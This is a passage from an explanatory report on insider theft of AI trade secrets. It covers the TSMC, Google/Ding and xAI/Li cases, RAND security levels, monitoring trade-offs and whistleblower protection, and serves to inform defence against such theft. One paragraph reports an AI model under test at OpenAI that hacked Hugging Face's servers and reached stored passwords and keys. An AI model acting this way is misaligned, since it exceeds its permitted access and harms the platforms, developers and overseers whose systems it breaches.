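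It is less certain that the data helped Tokyo Electron. According to Marks Gray, the court found that the material was meant to improve the company's bids, but the reported findings do not mention a machine that passed TSMC's tests because of the photographs, or an order that followed. The case shows that an employee of a capable supplier thought a fragment was worth risking prison for, or at least worth what he thought was a small risk, but it cannot show how much the fragment was worth.

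Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept much of the objection for AI, since a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it. But they say a thief without those resources could sell the recipe to someone who has them, or use it to close one gap instead of copying a whole system. Chen Li-ming had a similarly narrow aim, to improve the bid for his employer's machines.

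The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company that already trains large models but has fallen behind on one technique. It might need to learn only which of several approaches worked for a rival, without needing the rival's whole codebase, and could save months by not testing the others. RAND's researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer that had obtained the method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, although it would not have gained a finished model.

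Some insights, such as techniques for adjusting a finished model or getting better answers from it, are often much cheaper for a thief to use. A small team could apply them to a model whose weights are already public, without paying for a full training run. Stolen etching data can't really be used this way, because even the best test results are useless to someone who cannot build an etcher.

So the objection narrows the list of who could profit from a theft, and the list depends on what is stolen. An expensive training method would be useful mainly to competitors and well-funded states, which are also the organisations most likely to hire a developer's former staff or have friends among its current staff. The list is longer for weights, because a thief needs computers to run the model but none of the skill that went into making it.

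### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

As of December 2025, there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The nearest well-known incident was in March 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA language model leaked online. Meta had been sharing them with approved researchers, so the leak was closer to a breach of trust by someone with access than to a break-in by an outsider. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* credits the leak with starting an ecosystem of derivative models, which illustrates how little else a recipient needs once they have the weights.

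The most prominent AI security breach since then involved an AI model, not employees. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026)). The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, which in computing usually means passwords and access keys, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Keys like these might give access to a model's weights, but no confirmed theft of a closed model appears to have become public since the safety report's cut-off.

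This clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and one that does has commercial reasons to keep quiet. If an AI developer took as long as TSMC did to notice the first copying, it might only now be discovering a theft from early 2025.

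## What do insider cases at AI companies add, and which safeguards follow?

Google took nineteen months to discover that one of its engineers was copying files, about as long as TSMC took. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. Google found those uploads on about 29 December 2023.

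### Linwei Ding and Google

The indictment alleges that Ding pasted text from company documents into the note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. He moved more than 1,000 files in just under a year. They described Google's AI chips, the machines that house them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Like the TSMC material, the files were mostly engineering documentation, and none of the seven categories of secrets in the charges consists of model weights.

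Google's controls, as the indictment describes them, were good. They included logs of file transfers, software that monitored data leaving the network, and limits on who could open the most sensitive documents. Ding's job allowed him to open those documents, and the software was probably less likely to flag the pasted notes than the original files.

Google noticed Ding only after he uploaded more files, this time from China, on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. That week a colleague was scanning Ding's badge at his American office so that he would seem to be there. Google searched his full network history three weeks later, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before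 his one-way flight to Beijing.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, trial evidence showed that he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which must have been after he signed the statement. His lawyers argued that nothing showed he meant to use the documents, and that he "intended to do stuff that he never actually did" (Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

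Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August 2026 but upheld his theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found that Ding had at most "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

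Prosecutors in Taiwan would not have needed to prove the link to a government, because their overseas-use offence requires only an intent to use a listed technology abroad. The offence carries at least three years in prison. Even so, American law did not require a short sentence for Chhabria, because each theft count allowed up to ten years.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

The claims against Xuechen Li, one of the first twenty or so engineers at Elon Musk's company xAI, are still allegations. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to his own storage on 25 July 2025, and deleted logs to hide the copying. Also on 25 July, he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI, and on 1 August signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything.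 xAI says it found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs.

According to xAI, Li admitted taking the files in a handwritten statement and in two meetings that his criminal lawyer attended. In court, his lawyer reportedly accepted that the judge would issue a temporary order, but warned that parts of it might make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case (Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025)).

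Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted the order on 2 September 2025. *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for inspection, though he could still object on grounds of self-incrimination. It barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other rival until xAI confirmed that its files were gone. The order rests on a preliminary view of the evidence and does not decide whether Li stole anything. No criminal charge or later ruling on that question has been reported.

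xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. In June 2026 Lin dismissed that suit for good because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets or that its engineers knew of any disclosure, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She reasoned that a looser rule could make employers liable merely for asking candidates about past work (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*). Tokyo Electron Taiwan faced a much stricter test, since it had to show that it had done its utmost to prevent the offence. An American company that hires from a rival therefore has less legal reason to search its own systems for the rival's documents.

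| | TSMC | Google: Ding | xAI: Li (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Own rights, or a colleague's login | Own rights | Own rights |
| Motive | Chen Li-ming's performance at work; his helpers' motives are unclear | Business ventures in China | To take secrets to a new job at OpenAI |
| Recipient | Tokyo Electron Taiwan | His own accounts and computer | His own storage; no proof that OpenAI received anything |
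| Time to discovery | From 5–10 weeks to nearly two years | 19 months | 17 days |
| Legal result | Prison terms of 2 to 10 years; suspended company fine | Just under a year in prison; appeal pending | Temporary order; no reported ruling on the theft claim |

The time to discovery varies most. xAI may have had better monitoring, but a single upload just before a resignation is also easier to spot than a year of small ones. All these figures come from thefts that companies eventually noticed, so they probably understate how long detection takes.

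Both Ding and Li signed declarations that they had kept nothing. Ding's was false, and xAI says Li's was too. A signed declaration gives a company grounds to sue but doesn't show what has left, which the logs could have shown. If Google had searched Ding's full history when it first questioned him, it would have found the older uploads three weeks sooner. If xAI had checked Li's logs when he resigned, it could have confronted him before he left. Searching an employee's full logs after any resignation or serious alert takes an analyst a few hours and probably gives the most protection for the effort of any safeguard these cases suggest.

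### Five weaknesses, five repairs

The hardest of TSMC's weaknesses to fix is that people can photograph screens. A company can ban phones from rooms where people open its most sensitive files. A ban would have stopped the session in Hsinchu, but only if it had covered TSMC's meeting rooms for visitors. A company can also display the viewer's name faintly across every page, which does not prevent a photograph but helps to trace one. In Chen Wei-chieh's case, the pages would have shown the name of the colleague whose login he used. Neither measure stops a researcher from remembering a method. Phone bans are also inconvenient, especially where staff use their phones to log in, so an AI developer would probably use them only for a small set of documents.

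Blocking remote access would have prevented Ko Yi-ping's session at home, but he could still have opened the file at the office, as Wu Ping-chun did. A block would disrupt an AI developer's work more than it might seem, because large training runs continue through the night and the engineers who repair them need to connect from home. A sensible compromise would let them restart a failed machine remotely but not read design documents or experimental results.

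Location checks are a weaker alternative. Google automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China, yet Ding uploaded files from there. Google also had an alert for logins that did not match an employee's badge record. If Ding logged in from a Chinese address on a day when a colleague scanned Ding's badge, the two records should have conflicted, but the indictment does not mention an alert.

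Shared passwords are much easier to deal with. If a login also requires a physical security key and a fingerprint, a borrowed password is useless, and Chen Wei-chieh would have needed his colleague's active help for about a year. The keys are cheap, though some staff will object to giving a fingerprint. Stronger logins would not have stopped Ding, because he used his own account, and his employer already required a second proof of identity. The scans of his borrowed badge also show that people will lend a physical credential to a friend.

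No technical control deals well with friendships between current and former staff. A company could require two employees at every meeting with a supplier, which would have made the Hsinchu session riskier for the participants. Ordinary escort rules might have achieved nothing, since Wu could have been the escort. The company could also require staff to report former colleagues who ask for internal data. Neither rule is easy to enforce in a private home. A broader duty to report friendships would be intolerable in AI research, where people change employers often and many of their friends work for competitors. A rule limited to data requests is easier to defend, and it gives employees a polite reason to refuse.

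TSMC's last weakness was outside the company, in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage. A customer can require its suppliers to search their systems for documents that carry its name or confidentiality marks, including text inside images. Such a search might have found Chen Li-ming's uploads, but only after the theft, and it would have missed whatever stayed on his phone. The supplier also has to pay for the searches and look through its own employees' files. AI developers' equivalent suppliers include cloud companies and contractors who prepare training data. Unlike Tokyo Electron Taiwan, many of them need some of the developer's secrets to do their work, so the contract also has to limit what they receive.

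### How much security is enough?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues arrange protections for algorithmic insights into five levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. Their scheme describes what a company would probably need to protect a certain insight from a certain attacker, but does not recommend a level. The levels add to RAND's earlier scale for model weights, and a company can choose a different level on each scale. For example, it might hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

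Levels 1 and 2 consist of basic security and established industry practice, which RAND expects to add little burden to daily work. Many leading developers may already meet them.

Level 3 is the first that deals seriously with insiders, and RAND thinks an ordinary company can probably reach it. It has four main additions:

- Formal data classification sorts documents by sensitivity and attaches rules to each class. Without it, a company cannot say which files should be closed to remote readers or kept in phone-free rooms.
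- An insider-threat programme gives someone the job of connecting warning signs. In Ding's case these included unusual uploads, long stays in China and an outside company, and each meant less alone than together.
- Network segmentation divides the company's systems, so that a login for one part does not open the rest.
- Supply-chain assurance checks the companies that provide equipment, software and services.

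Google seems to have had much of this in place while Ding was copying files. According to the indictment, it restricted sensitive files to relevant staff and combined badge, location and login records in a database that both software and analysts reviewed. He still went unnoticed for a year and a half. Reaching level 3 therefore requires testing the tools as well as having them, for instance by asking a trusted employee to paste harmless marked documents into notes and upload them, and timing how long the security team takes to respond.

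The safeguards at levels 4 and 5 change the nature of the workplace. RAND's examples include isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these may be impossible without a government's help. If the vetting meant an American security clearance, which ordinarily requires citizenship, a developer would lose many of its researchers or have to keep them away from its best work. RAND advises companies that may eventually need these levels to plan now for the parts that take a long time, such as buildings and vetting.

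The insiders in the three cases used a phone, a colleague's password and ordinary uploads, and a well-run level 3 programme would have had a fair chance against each. The higher levels make sense against a state willing to recruit or coerce staff, but building shielded rooms while nobody reads the logs is a poor use of a company's money.

Developers say less about insiders than about outside hackers. xAI's complaint lists background checks, security training, disk encryption and software to detect data leaving the company. That list and the one in Google's case come from legal documents in which it was necessary to show that the owner had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets, so neither is likely to cover gaps in detail. Anthropic was more candid in May 2025, when it tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model. It required two people to authorise access to the weights and limited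 how fast data could leave the systems holding them, but said its standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

Limiting outgoing data protects model weights far better than insights. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, an insider would need 1,000 days to take a one-terabyte model but could take a training recipe on the first day.

### What compartments cost

RAND's central principle from level 2 upwards is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person can access only what their work requires. The xAI case is a good argument for it. xAI alleges in its complaint that Li had access to components across its entire technology stack, and Bloomberg Law reports that he was accused of taking the "entire code base". If xAI had divided its code into ten equal compartments and given him access to one, he could have copied only a tenth of it.

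Real companies are hard to divide into compartments because senior researchers and the engineers who maintain shared systems need to work across them, and these are often the people whose departure would do the most harm. Compartments limit how much an insider can take, but they don't make theft less likely. Ding, for example, had a legitimate need for the files he copied.

Compartments hinder research, though the effect is hard to measure. A team that cannot see another team's failed experiments will repeat some of them, at great expense if each uses thousands of chips. Researchers also find useful combinations of ideas by accident, in conversations that compartments are designed to prevent. RAND expects security at levels 4 and 5 to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because insights spread through everyday conversation and documents. Compartments also hinder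 safety work, because someone investigating why a model behaves badly may need its training data, training method and test results, which could be in three different compartments.

Monitoring has a different drawback, because most of the people it flags will be innocent. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, five of whom steal something in a year. If its system catches four of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will produce about 54 alerts, about 50 of them for innocent employees. A company that treats each alert as an accusation will quickly lose its staff's trust. A developer can limit the damage by logging access to sensitive files instead of recording private messages, telling staff what it records, and having a second person review each alert before anyone questions the employee.

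Suspecting employees because of their nationality would be unfair and a poor way to find insider threats. Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals, but xAI says Li was taking its secrets to an American competitor, and TSMC lost its secrets to the local subsidiary of a Japanese supplier.

### Keeping a way out for whistleblowers

An employee who gathers evidence that a company has hidden a dangerous test result can look like a thief. Both open files outside their usual work and may copy them. Confidentiality agreements add to the employee's risk. xAI's agreement covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, which an anxious employee could easily take to include a failed safety test.

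In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, under which xAI sued Li, protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or reports about conduct that is dangerous but legal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly fills the second gap by requiring large developers to give employees who manage serious safety risks an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers.

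Such a channel can work alongside an insider-threat programme only if the security team cannot see who uses it. Employees should also be able to use it without copying anything. They could identify a document by its title or location, and an investigator who answers to the board or a regulator could retrieve it with access that managers cannot block. The company could then strictly forbid taking files, with no exception that a thief could claim.
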